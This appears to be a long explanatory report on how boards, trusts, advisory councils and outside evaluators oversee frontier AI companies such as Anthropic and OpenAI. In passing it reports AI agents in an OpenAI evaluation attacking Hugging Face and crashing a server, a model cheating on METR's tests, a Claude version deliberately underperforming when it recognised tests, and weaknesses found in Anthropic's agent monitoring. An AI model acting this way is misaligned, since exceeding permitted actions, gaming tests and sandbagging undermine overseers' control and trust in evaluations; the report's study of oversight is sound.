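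Investors may also be able to override the trust. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that, by the lawyers' own account, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers. loops found nothing in the charter that allowed this, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. On 22 October, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the trust's terms as undisclosed, so outsiders could not judge how secure its power was, even though they could see whom it had appointed.

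The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Only the chair, the global health expert Neil Buddy Shah, remains from the original five, and one seat is empty. The other trustees are Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

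Before Stubbs joined, Kingston thought the trust was well equipped to consider foreign policy and economic disruption, but less equipped to consider the risk of losing control of AI. Mowshowitz similarly thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". So when the trustees judge a research plan, they may need someone else to tell them whether its technical claims are plausible.

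### What the trust can do about a research plan

If Anthropic planned a training run that its trustees considered too dangerous, they would probably first hear about it in a briefing. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has committed the company to briefing them regularly on plans and developments related to its risk reports, including training, tests of what models can do, protections and risk analyses. The policy does not set a frequency or require a briefing before a decision. The trustees also receive the full safety roadmap, which leaves out capability research.

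The trustees would normally next receive a risk report that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had already approved. The trust could then use the power it gained in April to request an outside review, which may cover only part of the report and may be private. Such a review would help trustees who lacked technical expertise, but the executives could reject its recommendations.

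The trust can also trigger the compulsory review of heavily redacted reports. The review is compulsory if any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust decides that the public version leaves out too much. This applies only after the company has concluded that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research.

The trust has its strongest direct power when marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, because the risk report then needs approval from both the trust and the board. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the role is "major". The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so one of the two executives who normally approve the report may also decide whether the trust and the board must approve it.

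The trustees have less influence over the rules themselves. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board only has to consult the trustees before approving them.

For an ordinary training run, then, the trustees' last resort would be to replace directors and hope the new ones changed the plan. This would be slow and very public. It would also challenge the core of Anthropic's business, since Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. The threat of replacing directors may still give weight to what trustees say in a briefing, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

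Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about a few kinds of action, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. loops thinks this notice is meant to let the trust stop those actions through its directors. Advance notice of major training runs would give the trustees the same chance to intervene in research.

The board receives some information that the policy does not promise to the trust. Anthropic gives the board quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches, and must promptly notify it of any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to loops, the trust chose both of them.

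Under Anthropic's policy until October 2024, the board was expected to approve the company's tests for dangerous abilities in advance. The company dropped this because its most accurate tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical. That is a sensible reason, but directors lost a chance to influence the evidence before anyone knew the results.

The trust is not publicly known to have changed a research plan. Its visible decisions have been appointments.

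### What OpenAI's directors did not know

OpenAI's board in 2022 and 2023 had more direct power than Anthropic's trust has now. It ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and it could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. After employees revolted and investors applied pressure, Altman returned four days later and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

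Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, explained the complaint in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. She also said Altman had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. According to Toner, he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could hardly tell how well those processes were working.

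According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told the board that a safety panel OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three disputed additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. Hagey also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and that a director heard about it from an employee rather than from Altman.

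The company disputed Toner's account. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the crisis, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject. He pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Taylor and another new director, Larry Summers, wrote in *The Economist* that they had found Altman highly forthcoming.

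These answers do not fully address Toner's complaint. The review could be right about why the board fired Altman even if the directors had received poor information about safety. Altman could also have been more open with the new directors than he was with the old ones.

The failure to tell the board about ChatGPT may have been innocent, though. OpenAI released it as a "research preview", based on a family of models that was already available, and few people there expected it to become so popular, so managers may not have thought the launch important enough to report. A board that relies on managers to decide what is important will sometimes miss things even when nobody means to mislead it.

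In an October 2025 deposition for *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure, Ilya Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors while he was a director and OpenAI's chief scientist. The memo accused Altman of a pattern of lying, and most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The directors therefore judged Altman mainly on evidence from two of his senior colleagues. This was better than nothing, but regular reports that the board could check would have been much better.

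The public dispute is mostly about product launches, safety approvals and Altman's personal interests. It reveals little about how managers described their longer-term research plans to the board, or whether the directors tried to change them.

Fortune (2026) describes a Harvard Law paper arguing that the directors harmed investors and defeated their own purpose, since Altman stayed while the board members concerned about safety left. The board had used its strongest power without convincing the people it needed to carry out the decision. The power to delay a single model, which OpenAI's safety committee now has, would have been easier to use.

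### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman as a member. That September, Altman left the committee and it became an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Managers would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and it could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns.

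The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after obtaining 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), an assessment by lawyers at two advocacy groups, explains what the concessions require.

The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors. The committee oversees safety and security in model development and release. It can require protective measures, including halting a release, and has a contractual right to approve company actions related to safety and security. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but can observe all of that board's meetings.

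The agreements also require OpenAI's directors, on safety and security matters, to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors must balance the company's public purpose against the interests of stockholders and of the people its conduct affects. A director who wanted to delay a profitable model would have an easier legal argument at OpenAI.

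The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more information before its final review had also caused delays on many other occasions, and he reported no pushback from the company. This is the clearest known case of either company's oversight body changing what the company did, though outsiders don't know which models were involved, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted.

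These delays affected models and are not known to have changed a research plan. The committee's responsibility for development suggests it could intervene earlier. But OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or explained which actions count as relating to safety and security. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI needs the committee's approval to start a risky training run.

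The agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raised the same question about information that Toner had raised about the old board. On 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to one of the company's evaluations, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later.

Not For Private Gain points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about these earlier failures or took part in the decisions. The committee is overseeing the investigation, but that came after the attack. Its right to halt a release would not have helped, because OpenAI was still testing the models.

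The committee may also lack the staff to find such problems itself. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone overseeing the company full-time. The company must provide the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, but the agreement covering this support is not public.

At the trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain presents this as a worrying sign of how OpenAI's leaders see the nonprofit's role. But Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so his answer is weaker evidence about oversight than the nonprofit's lack of such researchers.

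Most members of the OpenAI Foundation's board also sit on the board of the company they oversee. The agreements required the Foundation to have at least two members who do not sit on the company's board by late October 2026, but in early September Kolter was the only one. That month the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. He will observe the company's board without a vote, so his appointment appears to meet the requirement.

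Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, is well prepared to judge whether a lab's safety argument holds up. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and has evaluated advanced models for the US government.

He still advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but will take no part there in matters concerning OpenAI or in any model evaluations. This reduces the conflict of interest, but the government loses his help with evaluations. Adding one more expert to a part-time committee is also no substitute for staff who can follow the company's research week to week.

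Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, based on Kolter's testimony. It rated the company "potentially noncompliant" on resources for the nonprofit and on putting the mission first in safety decisions. It rated OpenAI "presumed compliant" on many other promises, which often means only that there was no public sign of a breach. The group is not neutral, since it considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, but it credits OpenAI where it finds evidence of compliance.

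It also found that the company's *Preparedness Framework* did not reflect the agreements. OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, so its account of who can stop a model omits the committee's power to require protective measures.

The attorneys general can press for better answers. Leaders of the company and the nonprofit must meet regularly with the attorneys general's offices, and the company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain calls for the first report to explain how managers informed the committee about incidents and what the committee did in response. No comparable agreement with a public official backs Anthropic's trust.

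### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind's review bodies are internal. In 2025 DeepMind described a Responsibility and Safety Council, led by two of its executives, which checks research, projects and collaborations against the company's AI principles. A separate council led by Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, recommends safety measures for artificial general intelligence. These groups can see research much earlier than an outside trustee would, but their members work for the company. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure within Google, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one.

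Meta's February 2025 framework leaves decisions about risky models to senior people inside the company. Meta's independent Oversight Board has no power over AI research. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so other investors can't force a change.

Microsoft's framework from the same month gives the final decision on releasing a high-risk model to executive officers or people they appoint. A committee of Microsoft's board oversees responsible AI along with environmental, social and policy matters, but Microsoft has not said that the committee can stop a particular model or research project.

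xAI has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's committee. The framework it published in August 2025 assigns risks to internal "owners" and does not describe an independent body with power over them. The company started as a benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped that status the year before.

The board committees that companies have promised under a White House accord may narrow these differences. The table compares the arrangements described here. Its entries for the last four companies are as of 2025.

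| Body | What it learns | When | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Briefings, the full roadmap, and risk reports with staff criticisms | Briefings at no fixed interval; reports normally after executives approve them | Elect and remove most directors, subject to a check on one seat; request reviews and approve reviewers; block a report that relies heavily on marginal risk |
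| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Safety evaluations of major models; its chair observes company board meetings | Before release; unclear for earlier research | Require protections, halt a release, and approve certain company actions |
| OpenAI's board, 2022–23 | What managers reported, and later a memo from Sutskever | In ChatGPT's case, after launch, according to Toner | Dismiss the chief executive |
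| Google DeepMind's councils (internal) | Research and projects under review | Can be during research | Review and recommend |
| Meta's senior decision-makers (internal) | Risk assessments | Before release | Decide, as part of management |
| Microsoft's executive officers (internal) | Risk assessments | Before release | Decide, as part of management |
| xAI | No independent body | — | — |

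## Advisory councils that can only advise

Members of an advisory council can argue with managers, speak publicly if their terms allow it, and resign. They can't replace directors, as Anthropic's trust can, or hold back a model, as OpenAI's safety committee can. AI companies have set up several such councils since 2014, but the clearest case of a company taking this kind of advice comes from a maker of police equipment.

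### The board DeepMind's founders asked for

DeepMind sold itself to Google in January 2014. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that its founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its artificial general intelligence (AGI). Facebook offered the founders more money but would not agree to these conditions. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian three years later that DeepMind chose Google partly because Google promised a "neutral ethics and safety board", though he said he hadn't been privy to the details of the negotiations.

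The founders apparently gave up money to get this board, so they probably wanted it for more than publicity. The public learned about it from a leak, and DeepMind later confirmed its existence but refused to name the members. Mustafa Suleyman, one of the founders, said at a 2015 conference, "We will make it public in due course", according to Business Insider's *Google*. Google had already shown that it could run a council openly. In 2014 it set one up on the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people have some search results about them removed. That panel met in public, although Google's own chairman and chief legal officer led it.

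DeepMind's board first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room next to Elon Musk's office at SpaceX, according to three people familiar with the meeting cited by Metz and colleagues. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) says Musk was a member and names four other people who took part: Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. None of the five was an ethicist, and three worked for the companies the board was supposed to watch.

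Neither account describes what DeepMind presented. Hassabis said in January 2016 that the board's purpose at that point was largely to "educate the people on that board as to the issues", which suggests a briefing on the state of the research rather than a plan for members to judge. The board never published any advice. According to R&D World, Musk called the board "basically bullshit".

R&D World reports only that one meeting. A second would have been difficult because DeepMind would have been briefing people who were backing a competitor. Musk had helped to found OpenAI by the end of 2015, and Hoffman later joined its board. Musk told a court in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital forms of life, as Fortune (2026) reported. Page had said this at Musk's birthday party, a few weeks before the meeting.

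DeepMind's leaders and Musk also disagreed over what such a board should worry about. Musk thought AI might destroy humanity, but Suleyman said in 2015 that this kind of concern had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues".

DeepMind nevertheless continued to describe the board as active. Hassabis said in January 2016 that it was "progressing very well", and a year later a spokesperson talked about the time it took to prepare experts from outside AI. In 2019, Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, published in The Economist's magazine *1843*, revealed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. A person familiar with the sale told Hodson that the contract gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. Another source said all three founders sat on this board, which may not be the same group that met at SpaceX.

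Formally, a board like that could do much more than advise. But its main power would take effect only once AGI existed, and by then DeepMind would have made most of the important research decisions. Because DeepMind's founders were members, the board was also better suited to protecting the company from Google than to preventing harm the company itself might cause to others.

Fudzilla (2021) reported that when the talks about DeepMind's autonomy within Google ended in 2021, Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Suleyman, who had moved to Google by then, was a member. DeepMind's founders had asked for independent oversight seven years earlier.

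### Health reviewers who could speak freely

DeepMind set up a much more open panel for its health work. In February 2016 it started a division under Suleyman to develop Streams, an app that would warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. Streams needed sensitive patient records, so Suleyman created a panel of independent reviewers, including Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. Suleyman said DeepMind would not pay the reviewers or put them under contract, and that they would be "free to speak publicly about what we're doing".

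The reviewers first met in June 2016 and planned to meet four times a year. By then DeepMind was already receiving patient data from its first partner, the Royal Free hospital trust in London, so they could examine that arrangement but not influence how it began. Britain's information commissioner later found that the trust had broken the law in handling the data.

The panel published its findings in 2017 and 2018, warning in the second report that DeepMind Health could gain too much monopoly power. A few months later, in November 2018, Google announced that it was absorbing the division into its own health business, a change that ended the panel. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice, as Hodson learned from documents released under freedom of information law. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products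 or services". DeepMind told Hodson that no contracts had moved to Google yet and that none would without the partners' consent.

One reviewer, Mike Bracken, had left in December 2017. Several people familiar with his departure told Hodson that he thought the panel was more window-dressing than real oversight. He had asked Suleyman, who scoffed, to give the reviewers the accountability and powers of non-executive directors. DeepMind's spokesperson had "no recollection" of this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, argued that it provided "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, because its members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly.

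Bracken and Huppert described different kinds of power. A non-executive director sees and votes on a company's plans before it acts but usually has to keep them private, while the reviewers could speak publicly but had no vote. Bracken's version might have given them earlier warning of the move to Google, though a subsidiary's directors can rarely stop its owner from reorganising it.

### Google's nine-day council

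In late March 2019, Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. According to The American Genius, the council was to meet four times that year and discuss facial recognition, fairness in machine learning, military uses of AI, and whether AI might worsen economic inequality.

Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had reviewed a plan or given any advice. More than 2,000 Google employees had signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. James ran the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, had withdrawn.

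Even without that dispute, the council would probably have had little influence on research. Four meetings would have allowed a general discussion of military AI, but not enough time to follow a particular project closely and suggest an alternative. Google's employees had no formal role, yet they changed the company's decision in just over a week. They knew about the plan while Google could still drop it, and Google could not easily ignore so many of its staff.

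### Axon's drones

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, is a useful comparison because its ethics board saw real product plans and the company followed the board's advice on one but disregarded it on another. In 2019 the board advised Axon not to put face recognition on its cameras, because the technology wasn't reliable enough to justify that use. Axon agreed, and the board published its reasoning.

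The second plan was for a drone armed with a Taser. Axon first showed the board a limited version, a trial with police who might otherwise have to use a gun, and a majority of the members advised against it. Soon afterwards, in June 2022, Axon announced a far more ambitious plan for Taser drones in schools without consulting the board. The announcement was a response to a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas.

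Nine members resigned and publicly explained why. Axon paused the project at about the same time, but it had also faced considerable outside criticism, so the resignations were not the only reason. They did prevent Axon from presenting the drone as something its ethics board had considered and accepted.

Axon probably found it easier to follow the board's advice on face recognition because it had not yet promised anyone the feature, and other people were raising the same concerns about accuracy and bias. By contrast, the chief executive had championed the drone idea for years. The board had similar access and the same formal power in both cases, but got very different results depending on how much the company wanted the product.

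The replacement board's narrower scope may make the work more manageable for part-time members. It also lets the company keep its most controversial ideas away from the people most likely to object.

### OpenAI's well-being council and "adult mode"

OpenAI announced the members of its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. They are specialists in subjects such as mental health and how technology affects people's emotions. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as giving advice, asking questions and helping define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally, including about parental controls.

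OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* says that the council would advise on products, research and policy, but that "OpenAI remains accountable for the choices we make". This makes clear who decides, which is more honest than implying that a council has power it lacks. It also means that OpenAI can reject unanimous advice without breaking any promise.

On the day OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would soon offer erotica to verified adults. A few months later, in January 2026, the company briefed the council on this "adult mode", and all the members objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that AI-generated erotica could create unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to use it. One member,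 thinking of people who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported that OpenAI kept working on adult mode despite the eight-member council's reservations. The planned version was limited to text, but it isn't clear whether the council influenced that decision.

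The worry about minors turned out to be well founded. At one point OpenAI's age-estimation system classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million weekly users under 18, so if that error rate applied to all of them, about 12 million could have got in without trying to get around the check.

OpenAI then postponed the launch indefinitely, while saying that adult mode was still coming. The council may have contributed to the delay, but OpenAI also had an inadequate age check and other unsolved safety problems, and it might have postponed the feature for those reasons alone. A newspaper, not OpenAI, told the public what the council members had said.

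By January the company had also been publicly committed to the feature for three months. Advisers who hear about a plan that late have to ask the chief executive to go back on a promise, which is much harder than asking him not to make it. Altman had reportedly announced adult mode without telling his own staff either.

### A council for cyber risk

OpenAI announced a second advisory group, the Frontier Risk Council, in December 2025. By then it was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk in cybersecurity. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported for Bloomberg that the council was meant to bring "experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners into close collaboration with our teams".

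This group is closer to the subject of a research roadmap than the well-being council. People who defend computer networks for a living could tell OpenAI which new abilities would help attackers most and which safeguards they expect to fail. Working closely with its teams could also let them see plans earlier than a council that meets a few times a year. But it makes them somewhat less independent, because people who help design a safeguard are not the best people to judge whether it is good enough.

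The attack on Hugging Face would be a good test of the council's value. Experienced defenders might well have judged the warning signs in June differently from OpenAI's staff, who let the evaluation continue. The council's members could have done so only if someone showed them the evidence.

### When advice made a difference

The table compares the cases by what the advisers knew and what they were free to do about it. Axon appears twice because its board dealt with two quite different plans.

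| Council and plan | When members saw it | What they could say publicly | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board: AGI research | A briefing in 2015, content unknown | Discussions were confidential | One reported meeting; in 2021, review mainly by Google executives |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers: Streams | After the first data sharing began | Anything they wished | Critical findings published; Google absorbed the division |
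| Google's 2019 council: broad topics | Never | Never tested | Google dissolved it after nine days |
| Axon's board: face recognition | Before Axon had committed itself | It published its advice | Axon took the advice |
| Axon's board: Taser drones | A limited version beforehand; the school version not at all | Members explained why they resigned | Axon announced the plan, then paused it |
| OpenAI's well-being council: adult mode | After the announcement, before launch | Its objections came out in the press | OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely |

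Seeing a plan early seems to have mattered most. The only clear success is Axon's decision on face recognition, where the board gave its view before the company had anything to take back. This fits Rosenbacke and colleagues' argument that a challenge has to come before the decision. But this is one unusually easy case, so it shows only that early advice can work.

DeepMind Health's reviewers freely used their right to publish but still couldn't keep the division separate from Google. Publishing works only if others are willing and able to put pressure on the company. The hospitals were better placed to do this than the reviewers, because DeepMind needed their consent to transfer the contracts.

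Advisers can exert pressure by resigning, but doing so destroys the council, or at least removes the members who care most. Bracken's resignation seems to have changed nothing, and the public learned of it over a year later. The nine members who left Axon together and publicly explained why were much harder to ignore. Threatening to resign probably works better than resigning, but a private threat that succeeded would leave no public record.

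These councils are known mostly because something went wrong. If an adviser persuades a company to drop a bad idea early, the company doesn't announce it and journalists have nothing to report. The public record therefore probably makes private councils look less useful than they are, though it's impossible to say by how much.

### Ethics washing, or candid advice

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company uses ethical language or ethics bodies to look responsible without changing what it does. Advisory councils easily attract this suspicion because the company gets credit when it announces the members, before anyone can know whether it will listen to them. It can also point to the council when politicians propose binding rules.

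DeepMind's ethics board is the critics' best example. Senior people at DeepMind cited it as one of the ways they were trying to "lead the way" on AI ethics, but for three years the company would not say who the members were or what they discussed. Outsiders could not tell whether the board did anything. Other companies were more open, including Lucid.AI, a small Texan company that named all six members of its ethics board.

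The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended DeepMind's silence. He told The Guardian that the board was meant to focus on long-term issues, so it was probably more important to do it well than quickly. He couldn't think of another case in which a small group bought by a large company had set up a way to make sure the buyer used its inventions ethically. His defense has some merit, since DeepMind was trying something new and a half-formed board might have done badly in public, but it gets weaker with each year that passes without a visible result.

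A better argument for privacy is that people speak more freely when they don't expect to read their words in a newspaper. A researcher can bring an unfinished idea to a private council and hear that it is dangerous, without first having to defend it publicly. If members can publish whatever they hear, managers may show them less. Outside boards are especially vulnerable to this because they know only what is public and what the company tells them, as Schuett and colleagues point out.

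Some people also expect less of a council. Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, thought a board like DeepMind's only needed to point out problems that developers of AI tools could miss, according to Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind*. By that standard, OpenAI's well-being council did its job in January 2026, whatever the company did next. But Lin's standard suits problems that the company has overlooked. OpenAI could surely foresee without experts that teenagers might try to use adult mode, but it needed someone to persuade it that this was a reason to stop.

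Privacy and accountability conflict less than this argument usually suggests, because the public doesn't need to know everything a council says. A company could keep the discussions confidential and still publish the members' names, which plans it showed them and when, and whether it followed their advice. Researchers could then be candid, and outsiders could see whether the council heard about a plan before the chief executive announced it. Transluce has taken a step in this direction by promising to report what OpenAI refuses to show it. DeepMind wouldn't disclose even the dates of its council's meetings, and a company that withholds that much can't reasonably expect outsiders to give it credit for having a council.

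## Outside evaluators and the terms of their access

Evaluators can run their own tests, so they depend less than an advisory council does on what managers choose to tell them. But the company still decides which models and documents they see, which employees they can talk to and what they may publish. Evaluators usually have to agree to these terms before they start work, and the terms largely determine how much they can tell anyone about the company's plans.

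Until recently, the terms were usually narrow. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, it received remote access to the finished model, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw written reasoning. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire. METR could report that it had caught the model cheating on its tests more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same way. Remote testing reveals much less about how a company uses a model internally or how staff respond when something goes wrong.

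Apollo Research argues that this is a serious gap, because many risks depend on the controls around a model as much as on the model itself. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025 Apollo Research found evidence that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at recognising tests and sometimes deliberately did badly on them.

The alternative is to put evaluators inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts. In one, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR said some would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

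In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the attack on Hugging Face from inside OpenAI. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI had planned for two days on site but agreed to more visits, six days in all, partly so that the evaluators could address limitations they had identified in earlier versions of their report. Being able to report what was missing seems to have helped the evaluators get some of it.

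### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic's procedure for outside review of its risk reports is unusually detailed, though the company calls it an experiment. Anthropic has to arrange a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the threshold for automated research.

Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. If an outside evaluator thinks one has and Anthropic disagrees, the company does not have to arrange a review. Its next risk report is due by February 2027. The company will then have to decide whether the finding it reported to investors in November applies to any model the report covers.

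Under the policy's timetable, the public might read a reviewer's comments about five weeks after the directors first see the report. Anthropic can divide the review among specialists, as long as at least one specialist sees each section.

Reviewers assess Anthropic's redactions as well as the report's evidence and reasoning. The most useful question about the redactions is whether they remove anything that matters to a reviewer's disagreement with the company. Without an answer, readers could not tell whether the reviewer and the company weighed the same evidence differently or whether the public version left out the decisive evidence.

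Reviewers must not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Anthropic promises no other restrictions, even on criticism of its conduct during the review. These terms are much better than the ones METR had at OpenAI in June, when the company's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the write-up. But Anthropic's terms apply to full reviews under the policy, and METR has also worked for Anthropic on other terms.

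### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was published on 20 October and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all its conclusions.

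It is good that METR disclosed this, but an unused veto can still affect what an evaluator writes. An evaluator who knows that the company can block publication may soften a criticism before the company sees it, and a list of later changes would not include that.

The second review, published on 5 November, covered automated research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a large amount of other non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say when it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly over whether the models of 15 July had crossed the early warning threshold, which METR thought plausible.

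On the same day, METR published the broader study behind this judgment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, a subject that the company's safety roadmap barely touches. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some of the redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what they concealed, so METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

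Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how a leading lab speeds up its research would help every competitor, including careless ones. But the same reason could justify withholding almost everything an outsider would want to know about a plan for more capable AI. As evaluators get closer to capability research, they can show the public less of their evidence, and readers have to trust their judgment more.

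That judgment was difficult here. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also quite uncertain about it. Some outsiders would probably reach different conclusions if they could see the evidence.

It is hard to tell how METR's assessment affected Anthropic. Five days after METR published it, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, but this does not show that METR persuaded the company, which also based its finding on what it expected from future models. The effect outside the company was clearer. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessment raised concern about how close leading companies were to AI that builds its own successors, and some people in the field are calling for new regulation.

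METR also published its opinion of the July models late, 16 weeks after the date it concerned and only four days before Anthropic published its own assessment of a newer model. An evaluator already inside the company could work faster. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that Anthropic has given six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

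### Who counts as independent

Readers who have to trust an evaluator's judgment need to know how close the evaluator is to the company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that the company could take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

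Anthropic has conflict-of-interest rules for the reviewers of its risk reports. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and everyone above them in the organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also cannot be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at the company. These rules cover some of Gyges's concerns, but they do not exclude a reviewer for having close friends at Anthropic or working in the same building as some of its employees.

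METR's disagreement over the threshold is some evidence that its social ties have not made it deferential. The objection about authority is harder to answer. When Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal powers, while METR is inside Anthropic because the company invited it. Charnock and colleagues cite American nuclear plants, where the regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each site. They warn that evaluators who stay long may grow too close to their hosts, and suggest that colleagues who work elsewhere periodically review their findings.

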